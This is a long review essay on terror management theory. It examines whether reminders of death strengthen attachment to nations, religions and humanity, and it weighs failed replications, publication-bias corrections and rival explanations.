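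The other two experiments took place at the University of Arizona, with Hispanic students and white students from English-speaking backgrounds, whom the researchers call Anglo. In one, students read a newspaper article about either a convicted Mexican drug smuggler or a missionary, Modesto Leon, who had helped build social services in inner cities. They then wrote about death or dental pain, and later rated abstract paintings by artists with Hispanic or Anglo names. After the article about the smuggler, writing about death rather than dental pain lowered the average rating of the Hispanic artists' paintings from 5.00 to 3.33 on a nine-point scale. After the article about the missionary, it raised the rating from 5.39 to 6.48. Ratings of the Anglo artists' paintings hardly changed.

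Hispanic students therefore marked down Hispanic artists who had no connection with the smuggler. Anglo students did the same, although they had no Hispanic identity to escape, so the Hispanic students may not have been trying to leave their group. Both groups may have judged the artists by what they had just read about Hispanic people.

To separate these explanations, the researchers measured distance from the group more directly. Students rated their own personalities on a list of traits, and later rated a Hispanic and an Anglo student on the same traits. The average gap between the ratings, on a 100-point scale, showed how different the students considered themselves from each person. Among Hispanic students who had read about the smuggler, the gap with the Hispanic student averaged 27.53 points for those who had written about death and 19.46 for those who had written about dental pain.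 They did not distance themselves from the Anglo student in this way, and Anglo students showed no similar pattern.

This is the clearest evidence that people can respond to a reminder of death by moving away from a group, but each condition had only 10 to 12 Hispanic students. The experiment also included a neutral article about ducks migrating to a local pond. With this article, the theory would normally predict that a death reminder brings people closer to their group. Instead, the Hispanic students were slightly further from the Hispanic student after writing about death (23.43) than after writing about dental pain (20.43). The difference means little with so few participants, but it does not support the usual prediction.

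Arndt and colleagues mention an earlier study with a similar result. Just before the football season, a reminder of death made American students identify more strongly with their university's football team. After the team lost its first game, the same reminder made students identify less with it and more with the university's basketball team.

In these experiments, people's attachment to a group changed when its reputation was at risk, even though its expected life stayed the same. The football team was about as likely to outlast the students after its defeat as before it, and women as a group do not become less permanent when one of them faces a maths test. This favours self-esteem over permanence as the reason people turn to groups. Both could still matter, since a person may want to live on only through something she can be proud of.

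### People who define themselves through groups

Belonging to a nation can offer little comfort to someone who does not see it as part of who they are. Routledge, Juhl and colleagues therefore predicted in *Who Uses Groups to Transcend the Limits of the Individual Self?* that reminders of death would strengthen group ties mainly in people who define themselves through groups, a trait psychologists call interdependent self-construal.

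They began by comparing 75 students at a Chinese university with 82 at North Dakota State University, because earlier research had found that Chinese people describe themselves more often in terms of groups. The students wrote about either death or extreme physical pain and then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I am a person who considers my nation important". The death reminder raised the Chinese students' scores but had no effect on the Americans'. The paper contains an error, because its overall average of 3.45 is lower than the averages for both halves of the sample (3.97 and 3.71).

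Differences between countries can have many causes, so the researchers also compared 71 North Dakota students. These students completed a questionnaire on how they defined themselves, wrote about death or pain, and read an essay praising their university. On average, writing about death made no difference to how much they liked the essay and its author. It raised the rating by 0.82 points on a nine-point scale among students who defined themselves strongly through groups. The rating seemed to fall by 0.55 points among those who did not, but this could be chance.

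Finally, Routledge and colleagues tried to change how people saw themselves. They asked 48 Christian students to write about either what they had in common with their family and friends or what made them different. A reminder of death made the students who had written about what they had in common more willing to make sacrifices for their religion, but had no detectable effect on those who had written about their differences. The researchers measured this willingness with three statements, including "My personal safety is not as important as the continuation of my religion". Unlike the measures of identification used in Padua and Valencia, that statement is directly about a group's future. However, the researchers combined it with the other two, so it is unclear whether the future in particular mattered.

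The first of these studies found no effect among the Americans, which is awkward for terror management theory because its early experiments mostly used American students. Routledge and colleagues suggest that a sample can show no effect on average even when some of its members respond strongly, and their second study supports this. But if researchers can always explain a missing effect by saying that the people in the sample did not define themselves through the group, no sample can refute the claim. To avoid this, researchers have to measure that trait in advance and predict who will respond, as Routledge and colleagues did in North Dakota. All these samples are also small, which makes chance findings more likely to look like real ones.

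### Whether identification lowers the fear

These experiments tested only how a reminder of death affects people's attachments. Most did not measure whether the attachment then reduces the fear. The word-fragment test in the Valencia experiment could have measured this, but the students completed it before they answered any questions about Spain. If they had completed another set of fragments afterwards, the researchers could have seen whether those who drew closest to Spain had fewer thoughts of death.

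For *The Effect of Group Identification on Death Anxiety*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) conducted an online survey of 504 people in China, aged 17 to 69. Participants reported how strongly they identified with their workplace or, if retired, with their community. They also reported how close they felt to its other members, their level of self-esteem, and how far they agreed with statements about death such as "I am very afraid of death".

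People who identified more strongly with the group reported less death anxiety. The correlation was −0.20, so differences in identification correspond to about 4 per cent of the variation in death anxiety. Death anxiety was more strongly correlated with self-esteem, at −0.32. Xiao and colleagues then fitted a model in which identification reduces death anxiety by two routes. In the first, identification raises self-esteem directly, which accounted for about 60 per cent of the total effect. In the second, it brings people closer to fellow members, which raises their self-esteem. This route accounted for another 18 per cent. Closeness had no significant effect on death anxiety except through self-esteem.

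These results are only correlations, although Xiao and colleagues describe them as direct evidence that group identification relieves death anxiety. The researchers measured everything once, without manipulating any variable, so another factor could explain the link. Older participants, for example, identified more strongly with their group and feared death less. The researchers adjusted for age, but not for a calm temperament, which could produce the same pattern.

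Even if the model has the causes in the right order, it is weak evidence for symbolic immortality. Most of the supposed benefit came through self-esteem, and the survey had no question about whether people expected their workplace or community to last. An employee can be proud of a firm she expects to close soon after she retires. The survey also measured only conscious fear, so it could have missed any effect on unconscious anxiety.

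Sani's surveys of perceived continuity share this limitation, and they measured social well-being rather than the fear of death. Among 150 people in Dundee, those who saw Scotland as more continuous over time felt less anomie, a sense of estrangement from society (correlation −0.27). A survey of 145 people in Valencia found a similar pattern for their region (−0.25). Sani suggested that a lasting group raises its members' self-esteem partly by offering symbolic immortality.

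At least one set of experiments on something close to identification has used a less obvious measure, death-thought accessibility (how easily thoughts of death come to mind). *We Are People* (Vaes, Heflick and Goldenberg, 2010) examined how people "humanise" their own group, meaning that they see its members as more fully human. Italian and American participants did this more after a reminder of death. In the American study, humanising the group also made thoughts of death less accessible, as one would expect if affirming a group helps to keep death out of mind.

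An alternative explanation, which does not involve groups, is that people may find it reassuring to think of themselves as more than animals, because animals die. *Embracing humanity in the face of death* (Vaes, 2014) reports a test of this in Australia, where people's sense of their group depends less on traits that only humans have and more on traits that humans share with other animals. After a reminder of death, Australians attributed more of the shared traits to their group, but no more of the uniquely human ones. Vaes concluded that the protection comes from strengthening the humanness of a person's social identity, not simply from distance from animals.

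Seeing a group as more human is not the same as identifying with it. An Australian could see Australians as more human than other people but feel little connection to them, or could identify strongly as Australian without seeing Australians as more human.

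## How far the experiments can be trusted, and what else could explain them

Most of the experiments on group identification had only a few dozen participants, so any one result could be due to chance. Defenders of terror management theory can answer that hundreds of experiments have found effects in the same direction. In *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (2010), Burke, Martens and Faucher statistically averaged the results of 277 of them, a method called meta-analysis. Reminders of death had an average effect of r = .35, where r is the correlation between receiving the reminder and responding as the theory predicts (0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one). At .35, the average person who had written about death would show the predicted response more strongly than about 77 per cent of the control group.

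*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports that the average experiment in this collection had 87 participants and the smallest had 17. A meta-analysis can't include results that nobody published, so if researchers publish their successes but not their failures, the average effect comes out too high, however many studies it covers. It also comes out too high if they analyse their data in several ways and report only the analysis that supports their hypothesis, which they can do without meaning to deceive anyone.

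### The failed replications

Researchers can largely avoid both problems by registering their plan before they collect data and reporting whatever they find. The best-known project of this kind on terror management theory is Many Labs 4, which Klein and colleagues published in 2022. Twenty-one American laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. Some laboratories followed a procedure that experts on the theory had advised on, while others designed their own, so that Klein and colleagues could test whether the advice made a difference.

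The main analysis covered about 1,550 people in 17 of the laboratories. Writing about death strengthened their preference for the pro-American author by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The average effect found by Burke and colleagues corresponds to about 0.75 standard deviations. The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* reports that the replication failed with and without the original authors' involvement. The team had registered several versions of the analysis, and Lakens (2022) notes that none showed the predicted effect.

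Terror management researchers Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski replied that Klein and colleagues had not followed their own plan. As they read it, the plan required at least 40 people in each group at each laboratory, and several laboratories had fewer. When they kept only laboratories that met this requirement and had used the expert procedure, they found a significant effect. The original authors had said that the effect might appear only in white participants born in the United States, or only in those who also identified strongly with the country.

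In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under both sets of rules using Bayes factors, which express how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. In the 699 people who met Chatard's requirements, the data favoured no effect by about 2 to 1. Among the 225 of them who were white, American-born and strongly attached to the United States, the data favoured an effect by 1.29 to 1, which is hardly better than even. Hoogeveen and colleagues then ran the analysis on all 45 distinct data sets that the competing rules could produce, and 43 favoured no effect. The other two favoured an effect by 1.5 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, and each used less than half of the original data.

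The reply therefore doesn't restore support for the original finding. In those 225 people, the estimated effect was 0.18 standard deviations, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.12 and 0.49. Many Labs 4 makes a large effect on Americans in general very unlikely, but the reply shows that it provides much less evidence about a modest effect on people who care a great deal about their country. These are the people for whom a nation could most plausibly serve as a defence against death.

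Treger and colleagues ran five studies, with 897 Americans in total, to extend the theory, but could not reproduce the basic effect they had planned to build on. In each study, some participants wrote about death and the rest about other topics, such as dental pain, a break-up or watching television. All of them then rated the author of an anti-American essay, whom people reminded of death should like less. In four of the studies, the reminder made no significant difference. In the other, with 230 people, those who had written about death liked the author more, at 4.14 on a seven-point scale against 3.60. Participants in the first two studies also set bail for an imaginary prostitute, a standard measure on which people reminded of death should be harsher. Those who had written about death set bail $55 higher than the rest in one study and $77 lower in the other, and both differences could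 be due to chance.

These studies also have weaknesses. The researchers did not register them in advance. Most participants took part online, some for 35 cents, and the researchers could not tell how long participants spent on the task meant to let thoughts of death fade. One study took place mainly in a laboratory, but only 21 of its participants both wrote about death and read the hostile essay. Treger and colleagues also suggest that the essays, which are about economic opportunity, may no longer concern a belief that young Americans would defend.

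*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* bears more directly on attachment to a group. It reports two experiments, one with 101 Norwegians in a laboratory and one with 784 Americans online, that tested whether reminders of death increase patriotism. The American experiment also measured how strongly people identified with their own group, as the experiments in Padua and Valencia had done, but with far more participants.

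### Whether the delay explains the failures

Terror management researchers often attribute failed replications to procedure, especially timing. They argue that symbolic defences appear only after a few minutes, when people can no longer keep suppressing thoughts of death. If participants rush the delay task, or think about death too coolly and rationally, the defences may never appear.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested the part of this account about thoughts of death. In 22 laboratories across 11 countries, about 3,400 students wrote about death or dental pain. Half then went straight to a word task, while the rest first read a news article about a renovated hotel and answered questions on it. In the word-fragment version of the task, students who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about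 dental pain, so the reminder had brought death to mind, but only slightly. The difference in the Valencia experiment had been 0.48.

Among the students who had written about death, however, those who read the article produced 0.20 fewer death-related words than those who did not. If people suppress thoughts of death at first, the students who read the article should have produced more. Rife and colleagues collected all their data online without supervision, and most of it during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many students may already have had death on their minds. They also did not measure attitudes, so a delay might still affect those. But a defender who relies on the delay now needs another reason to expect it to matter.

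Rife and colleagues suggest that their result is compatible with Many Labs 4 because writing about death may bring death-related words to mind without changing anyone's view of their country. Writing about cooking would presumably bring up words for food in the same way. Alternatively, the theory could be right about the fear of death, but its standard writing task may be too weak to show it.

### What remains after correcting for unpublished failures

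Statisticians have developed ways to estimate what a literature would show if researchers had published all their results. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, applied several of them to 64 results on a related prediction, that people reminded of death conform more closely to whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34 standard deviations before correction, and the corrected estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. One of the researchers, Brian Burke, had led the 2010 meta-analysis, so the criticism came from within the field.

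Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, examined the whole literature, using between 643 and 825 studies depending on the method. They corrected for publication bias in several ways and got conflicting results. Selection models, which estimate how many non-significant results are missing and adjust for them, gave an average effect of r = .18. Another method, which uses the tendency of small studies to report bigger effects to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, gave an effect slightly below zero. Other methods use only the significant results, on the principle that real effects produce more very strong results than chance does. These suggested that an exact repetition of a typical successful study would succeed only 19 to 25 per cent of the time.

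Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, but that most studies had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise researchers to plan for an effect of r = .18 and to follow expert guidance on procedure strictly. According to the same selection models, true effects in different experiments could range from r = −.47 to r = .66, so little can be inferred from the average about identification with groups in particular.

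The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack read the same data much more harshly in *R.I.P Terror Management*, a post on his blog Replication Index. He used z-curve, a method he helped to develop, to estimate how often all the studies, including the missing ones, would have produced a significant result. His estimate was 11 per cent, with a range from 5 to 21. The low end is the rate expected when none of the effects exist, so he argued that the published successes could all be false positives. He made a partial exception for 15 results too strong to be luck, but added that errors or fraud can also produce such results.

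In a later post, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses* on Replication Index, Schimmack alleged that Chen and colleagues had made a coding error by mistaking F-values for t-values. Studies report the strength of a result as either a t-value or an F-value, and in a comparison of two groups F is the square of t. Reading an F of 9 as a t of 9, when t is really 3, triples the apparent strength of the result. Schimmack calculated that correcting this lowers the average effect to about 0.17 standard deviations, roughly half the size that r = .18 implies.

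This allegation matters because he obtained an average effect of 0.63 when he applied his method to the data without the correction. It carries little authority, since it comes from a blog post by someone with a stake in one of the methods, but other statisticians can check it because Chen and colleagues shared their data. Both sides agree that the published record exaggerates the effect and that most of the experiments were too small, but they disagree about whether the remaining effect is small or negligible.

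### How many participants an experiment needs

The figures in this part are calculations of what this means for the experiments on groups, not findings from any study. They assume two equal groups and the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

An effect of r = .18 accounts for about 3 per cent (r²) of the variation in people's responses. It is equivalent to a difference between two group averages of d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.37 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size, known as 80 per cent power, an experiment needs about 15.7 / d², or 117, people in each group.

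| People per group | Power if r = .35 (Burke and colleagues) | Power if r = .18 (Chen and colleagues) | Power if d = .17 (Replication Index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (Padua) | 72% | 24% | 9% |
| 28 (average of past studies) | 78% | 27% | 10% |
| 44 (Valencia) | 93% | 40% | 12% |
| 117 | over 99% | 80% | 25% |
| 200 (advised by Chen and colleagues) | over 99% | 95% | 40% |

If the 2010 estimate had been right, the experiments in Padua and Valencia would have been large enough to detect the effect reliably. If the true effect is r = .18, the Padua experiment had about one chance in four of finding it, the Valencia experiment had two in five, and Sani's repetition in Valencia, with 80 students, had slightly less than two in five. All three would succeed only about one time in thirty, so either death reminders affect national identification more than they affect most other things, or other laboratories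 have tried such experiments, found nothing and not published the results.

Small experiments that find a significant difference also tend to overstate it. With 24 people per group, a difference must be at least about 0.58 standard deviations to count as significant, and with 44 it must be at least about 0.42. If the true difference is 0.37, any significant result from either experiment would overstate it. The experiment in which Hispanic students distanced themselves from their group had 10 to 12 people in each condition, so it would detect a difference of 0.37 about one time in eight. An experiment with 784 people in two equal groups, like the American one on patriotism, would almost never miss it.

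The evidence that reminders of death make people identify more with a group is weak, because larger and better controlled tests have tended to find smaller effects. These tests don't refute the claim, though. The best of them mostly measured participants' opinions of essay writers rather than identification itself, and the participants may not have cared much about the country they were supposed to defend.

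### Doubt about what follows death

Several researchers accept that a reminder of death can strengthen people's ties to their group, but deny that the fear of death is the reason. The failed replications weaken the case for their theories too, because those theories explain an effect that may not exist.

Michael Hogg, a social psychologist, holds that people identify with groups mainly to reduce uncertainty about themselves, because a group tells its members who they are and how to behave. Death raises this kind of uncertainty because nobody knows what follows it. Hogg's theory differs most from terror management theory in what it predicts for a person who is certain that death is the end. Terror management theory predicts that she should need her nation more than anyone else does, because she has no hope of literal immortality. On Hogg's view, a reminder of death should not change her attachment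 to her nation, because she is not uncertain about what follows death.

*Fear and uncertainty in the face of death* (Hohman and Hogg, 2011) reports two experiments on belief in an afterlife and national identification. The first, with 187 people, measured how sure participants were about an afterlife. The second, with 177, led participants to believe that there is an afterlife, that there is none, or that the matter is uncertain. In both experiments, a reminder of death strengthened national identification only among people who were uncertain. It did not do so among those led to believe that there is no afterlife, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people identify with a lasting group as a substitute for an afterlife.

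The second experiment divided its 177 participants among six combinations of reminder and belief, or about 30 in each. With groups this small, it could easily have missed an effect among those who were sure. Hohman (2012) followed it up in his doctoral dissertation. In an experiment with 112 people, a reminder of death raised identification only if he had not first boosted participants' self-esteem, as terror management theory predicts. In another, with 294 people, he found this pattern only among participants who felt highly uncertain. This suggests that the two theories may describe parts of the same process.

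Terror management researchers have evidence that points the other way. In 2003 Mark Dechesne, Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues gave participants texts arguing for or against life after death. A reminder of death made people work harder to protect their self-esteem if they had read that there is no afterlife, and less so if they had read that there is one. Hohman and Hogg measured national identification instead, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they conflict on whether being sure that death is the end calms people or makes them defensive. Jamie Arndt and colleagues also reported in 1997 that people defended their country after a death-related word had flashed on a screen too briefly for them to notice, so they were very unlikely to have been wondering about an afterlife. No study with samples as large as those of Many Labs 4 has settled the matter.

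### Losing control

Immo Fritsche, a German social psychologist, starts from the fact that people cannot prevent their own death. He argues that those who feel powerless as individuals turn to groups, which can act where they cannot. A trade union member who can't raise her own wages may still feel that "we" can. (Other researchers have used a similar idea to explain belief in scientific progress.)

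In experiments published in 2008, Fritsche, Eva Jonas and Thomas Fankhänel asked some participants to think about a death they had chosen for themselves, to separate the effect of control from the effect of thinking about death. Under terror management theory, this should have much the same effect as the usual reminder of death. But participants supported and defended their group more strongly only after the usual reminder. The test is clever because both groups thought about dying and only their sense of control differed.

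Terror management theorists can reply that thinking about a self-chosen death differs in other ways as well. Someone who imagines ending her life to escape a painful illness may see death as a relief or feel proud of her independence, and pride is one of the buffers their theory describes. They have also long argued that people want control largely because it helps keep them alive, so losing it is frightening partly because it brings death closer. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because no experiment could distinguish the theories if every threat counted as an indirect threat of death.

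On Fritsche's account, a group restores a feeling of control if it can get things done, so people who feel helpless should prefer an effective group with a short future to an ancient one that achieves nothing. Some of the research on control has also had trouble with unpublished results. *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat* is subtitled "A file drawer report", and "file drawer" is the term for studies that researchers leave unpublished.

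### Things that make no sense

Steven Heine, one of the researchers behind the 2025 literature review, proposed a broader alternative with Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs in 2006. They argue that people need the world to make sense, and that when something doesn't, people reaffirm other beliefs they hold, even unrelated ones. In their view, death is disturbing because it breaks so many of the connections people rely on, but in principle an absurd story or an impossible playing card should have the same kind of effect.

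In 2008, Proulx and Heine tested whether an odd event unrelated to death could have the same effect as a reminder of death. They replaced one experimenter with another in the middle of a session without telling the participants, most of whom did not consciously notice. The participants still set a higher bail for a prostitute than people who had dealt with one experimenter throughout, much as others did after a reminder of death. If the result is sound, an odd event alone can produce a response that researchers had treated as evidence of terror. However, the study used the same bail measure on which Treger and colleagues later found no effect of death reminders, so it needs a large replication as much as the original finding about death reminders does.

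In reply, terror management researchers tested whether absurd experiences prompt thoughts of death. In *Finding Death in Meaninglessness* (2016), Webber, Zhang and colleagues reported that threats to meaning made death-related words come to mind more readily. Perhaps people faced with nonsense lose some of the protection that an orderly world gives them, and begin to think of death without realising it. But the discomfort might come first, calling up many dark thoughts, some of them about death, and might itself cause the defensive reaction. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to prevent the thoughts of death while leaving the absurdity in place, and nobody has a reliable way of doing that.

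### Danger and the need for allies

The anthropologists Carlos David Navarrete and Daniel Fessler object to terror management theory because they think natural selection would not have produced an animal so paralysed by fear that it needed culture to calm it. Fear is useful because it makes animals deal with danger. For our ancestors, one of the best ways to deal with many dangers was to have allies, and people win allies by showing that they share the group's values. A participant who praises her country after thinking about death may be trying to win allies in this way.

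On this account, problems that others can help with should strengthen loyalty to the group even if they are not deadly. In experiments in the United States and Costa Rica, Navarrete, Fessler and colleagues found that people favoured their own nation more after thinking about problems such as theft or social isolation. Sani's experiments in Dundee, in which students imagined being let down by someone close, also fit the account well.

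Terror management theorists, among them Mark Landau and the theory's three founders, answered in 2007 that their theory is compatible with evolution. They argued that culture could have developed gradually, alongside human intelligence and the awareness of death, rather than arising to rescue people already paralysed by fear. They can also ask why a system for meeting danger would respond most strongly after a delay, when the person is no longer thinking about death. That objection is somewhat weaker now that Rife and colleagues' results have made the evidence for the delay look less solid. A better reply may be that people reminded of death sometimes distance themselves from their own group, as the Hispanic students did, which seems a poor way to keep allies. Navarrete and Fessler could answer that it makes sense to leave an ally who has been discredited.

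Allies are useful only if they are alive and nearby. If the coalition account is right, a person who has just thought about death should feel drawn to a village whose people would help her today, even if it will be abandoned in ten years. If people instead want something that will outlast them, the village should appeal to her less than a distant nation with a long future.

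## Humanity as the group one belongs to

Humanity would seem a better choice than any nation for someone who wants to belong to something that will outlast her. The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia both dissolved within the lifetimes of people who had been proud of them. Humanity has existed for some 300,000 years and, although it could become extinct, doesn't depend on any one state surviving. But it lacks a nation's rivals, flag and common language. Nearly all the experiments on death reminders and group ties concern nations, religions or universities, so they don't show whether identifying with humanity could give the same protection against the fear of death.

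### Measuring identification with all humanity

In *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012) introduced a questionnaire called the Identification With All Humanity Scale. They took the idea from the psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow, who thought that fully mature people care deeply about all human beings, not only their own groups. Such people seem to exist. According to *Identification With All Humanity as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, research on people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust suggests that the quality the rescuers most often shared was a sense "of belonging to one human family".

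Participants answer each of the scale's nine questions three times, about people in their community, people in their country and people all over the world. They rate from 1 to 5, for example, how close they feel to each group, how often they call it "we", how much they have in common with it, and how much they want to help its members in need.

The simplest score is a person's average answer about people all over the world. This "raw" score is high for anyone who feels warmly toward every group, so Hamer and McFarland also calculated a "pure" score in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity in adulthood* (2023). The pure score is a person's actual score for humanity minus the score predicted from their answers about community and country. Suppose one man gives 4 to all three groups, while another gives 4 to humanity but only 2 to his town and his country.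 Their raw scores are the same, but the second man's pure score is much higher.

People who score high on the scale tend to be sympathetic and to dislike hierarchy between groups. *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* reports that scores correlate at about .50 with concern for people in trouble and about .30 with the habit of seeing things from another person's point of view. The correlations with ethnocentrism, authoritarianism and a preference for some groups to dominate others usually lie between −.30 and −.60. Among Americans, high scorers were less likely to support a wall on the Mexican border (−.36). The editorial *Global human identification* (2023) reports that high scorers were more willing to wear masks to protect others during the COVID-19 pandemic.

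The scale measures something more specific than general kindness. Its correlation of .50 with sympathy means that sympathy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores, and *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes identification with humanity as more than empathy and general morality. Someone can be kind to everyone they meet and rarely think about people on other continents. Identification with humanity also differs from a moral theory. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a study of utilitarian thinking, treats it as a disposition to feel a certain way. In that study it was moderately correlated (.33) with the belief that people should help strangers as much as those close to them, but high scorers were slightly less willing to harm some people to save more (−.19).

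The scale combines caring about people with belonging to a group, which is a problem for a theory about living on through a group. *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity of the Identification with All Humanity Scale* reports that in three samples the questions fell into two sets, one about helping, responsibility and loyalty and the other about membership. The caring questions accounted for much of the scale's links with other attitudes. The split may not appear everywhere, since *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* reports that a single set fitted a Chinese sample's answers satisfactorily. But caring and belonging can also change separately. In American experiments described in *Global human identification*, researchers strengthened people's felt bond with humanity without changing their concern for humanity or their intentions to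 help slow the spread of COVID-19.

None of the nine questions is about the future. A doctor who treats refugees might score high without ever wondering whether humanity will outlast her, so a high score alone is not evidence that a person gets a sense of symbolic immortality from humanity.

### Death anxiety and attachment to humanity in surveys

If identifying with humanity is a defence against the fear of death, one might expect people who fear death more to identify with humanity more. Earlier surveys often found no link between fear of death and attachment to groups of any size. In *Enough Terror to Belong*, Li, Dang and Liu (2024) proposed that the link exists only above a certain level of fear.

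Li and colleagues draw on research into stress, which distinguishes a "cool" system of reflective thought from a "hot" system of emotional reaction. The cool system dominates until stress becomes high, when the hot system takes over. They suggest that a person who is mildly anxious about death deals with the anxiety directly and rationally, and turns to a symbolic defence, such as identifying with a group, only when it becomes strong. A graph of identification against death anxiety should therefore be flat at first and then rise, roughly in the shape of a J.

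This changes terror management theory considerably. In the threshold version, the strength of the fear determines which defence a person uses, whereas in the standard version people use rational defences first and symbolic ones later, however strong the fear is.

Their first study used a British survey from the start of the pandemic. Between 23 and 28 March 2020, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with 17 statements about death, such as "I find it really difficult to accept that I have to die". They also answered three questions adapted from McFarland's scale about each of three groups: their community, people from the UK and all humans everywhere. About a month later, 1,402 of them answered again.

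Li and colleagues tested whether death anxiety in March predicted identification in April, after allowing for how strongly each person had identified in March. The correlations were tiny, at .07 for community and country and .05 for all humans. These straight-line effects disappeared when the researchers also adjusted for age, sex, income, politics, anxiety about COVID-19 and several other things. They then fitted a curve:

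later identification = a + b × earlier identification + c × death anxiety + d × (death anxiety)²

The coefficient d was positive for all three groups, both before and after the adjustments, which means the line bends upward. Li and colleagues then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint to find where the bend lay. Below the breakpoint, death anxiety had no detectable relation to later identification. Above it, more anxious people identified more strongly. The pattern was the same for humanity as for community and country.

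The bend is statistically significant but very slight. Judging by the test statistics, the curve for humanity accounts for about 0.6 per cent of the variation that a straight line leaves unexplained. The breakpoints for the three groups also ranged from 2.35 to 3.41, a wide spread on a five-point scale. If a single emotional system takes over at a certain level of fear, the breakpoint should be about the same whichever group people turn to. A line that steepened gradually, with no threshold, could have produced much the same results.

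The second study used World Values Survey interviews conducted in 49 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022. The survey had no questions about the fear of death, so Li and colleagues used worry about a terrorist attack as a substitute. The 56,871 participants rated this worry and how close they felt to each of five places on four-point scales.

| Place | Average closeness (1 to 4) | Correlation with worry about terrorism | Closeness as worry increases |
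|---|---|---|---|
| Village, town or city | 3.37 | .08 | Flat, then rising |
| County, region or district | 3.21 | .07 | Flat, then rising |
| Country | 3.25 | .09 | Flat, then rising |
| Continent | 2.59 | .02 | Rising, then flat |
| World | 2.51 | .06 | Rising steadily |

The threshold appeared for village, county and country but not for the world. People who worried more about terrorism felt slightly closer to the world, but closeness rose at about the same rate across all levels of worry. This fits the older idea of a simple link between fear and attachment better than it fits the threshold model.

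Worry about terrorism is a poor measure of the fear of death. A woman in Paris may worry about what an attack would do to her children or to French politics. Terrorists often target a country itself, so people may rally to the country because it has an enemy. The four-point scale is also crude. The bend for village, county and country lies between the two middle answers, so the line on each side of it is based on little more than a comparison of two answers.

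Li and colleagues suggest that even slight worry about terrorism might remind people that countries cooperate against it, and so make them feel closer to the world. There are simpler explanations for the disagreement between the studies. In March 2020 a virus threatened people everywhere, while terrorism sets some people against others. The questions also differed, since the British participants rated their love and concern for "all humans everywhere" and the others rated their closeness to "the world". Someone who follows foreign news might also easily feel closer to the world and worry more about terrorism, without one causing the other.

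Neither study shows that fear causes identification. The British study comes closer because it measured fear first and controlled for earlier identification. But it did not control for general emotionality, and people who feel everything strongly may report both more fear and more love. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that identification would presumably reduce death anxiety, which would push the correlation toward the negative one that Xiao and colleagues had found in China.

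Li and colleagues think a threshold could explain why so many experiments on death reminders have failed. Writing a few lines about death may arouse too little anxiety to trigger a symbolic defence. But the students in Padua and Valencia also wrote only a few lines, yet they identified more strongly with their countries. If the task is too weak, those results need another explanation, and chance is an obvious candidate. Researchers could test the idea by arousing several levels of anxiety, as Li and colleagues recommend, provided they predicted beforehand where the threshold would lie.

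### Reminders of shared humanity

*Subtle Priming of Shared Human Experiences* (Motyl and colleagues, 2011) reports three experiments that brought humanity to mind and then tested whether a reminder of death still made people hostile to outsiders.

In one study, participants saw pictures of people from many cultures doing ordinary things that everyone does. The lecture slides *What can Terror Management Theory tell us about the problems of today's world?* report that other participants saw groups of Americans or individual Americans instead, and that the comparison topic for the death reminder was dental pain. The researchers then measured prejudice against Arabs with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. After the pictures of shared human activities, the usual effect of the death reminder seemed to reverse, but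 the reversal was not statistically significant.

The other two experiments used memories. In one, participants thought about what their favourite childhood memories had in common with those of people from other countries, and a reminder of death then no longer made them more negative about immigrants. In the other, participants did the same with painful memories, and the reminder no longer reduced their support for peace-making. Motyl and colleagues concluded from a mediation analysis that these effects came from seeing people across cultures as more similar.

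That conclusion does not show that humanity serves as a defence. A person can notice that a Syrian child loved her grandmother too without feeling part of a species that will live on. The experiments measured hostility to outsiders, which could have fallen for several reasons. Participants might have identified with humanity instead of their nation, as the theory of symbolic immortality would suggest. Or the memories might have made immigrants seem less foreign and so less threatening to the participants' view of the world.

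The task might also have made him think of tolerance as the value to live up to. Vail and Juhl (2015), in *An Appreciative View of the Brighter Side of Terror Management Processes*, argue that whether people respond to death helpfully or harmfully depends largely on which of their values are on their minds. They point out that reminders of death have made people give more to a local charity as well as attack their critics. The lecture slides list both compassionate religious teaching and shared humanity as ways to redirect how people respond to the fear of death. If a religious text can have the same effect, the improvement need not depend on seeing humanity as one's group. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring whether a death reminder, given after such a task, makes people identify more with humanity and expect humanity to last.

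### Reminders of a shared danger

*Drawing Attention to Global Climate Change Decreases Support for War* (Pyszczynski, Motyl and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment using climate change as a threat that all human beings face. Among 56 American college students, those who had thought about their own death were more supportive of a possible war with Iran, but this increase disappeared if they had also imagined the effects of climate change on the world. Because the experiment varied both the death topic and the climate topic, each combination can have included only about 14 students, fewer than in the Padua experiment, which was already too small.

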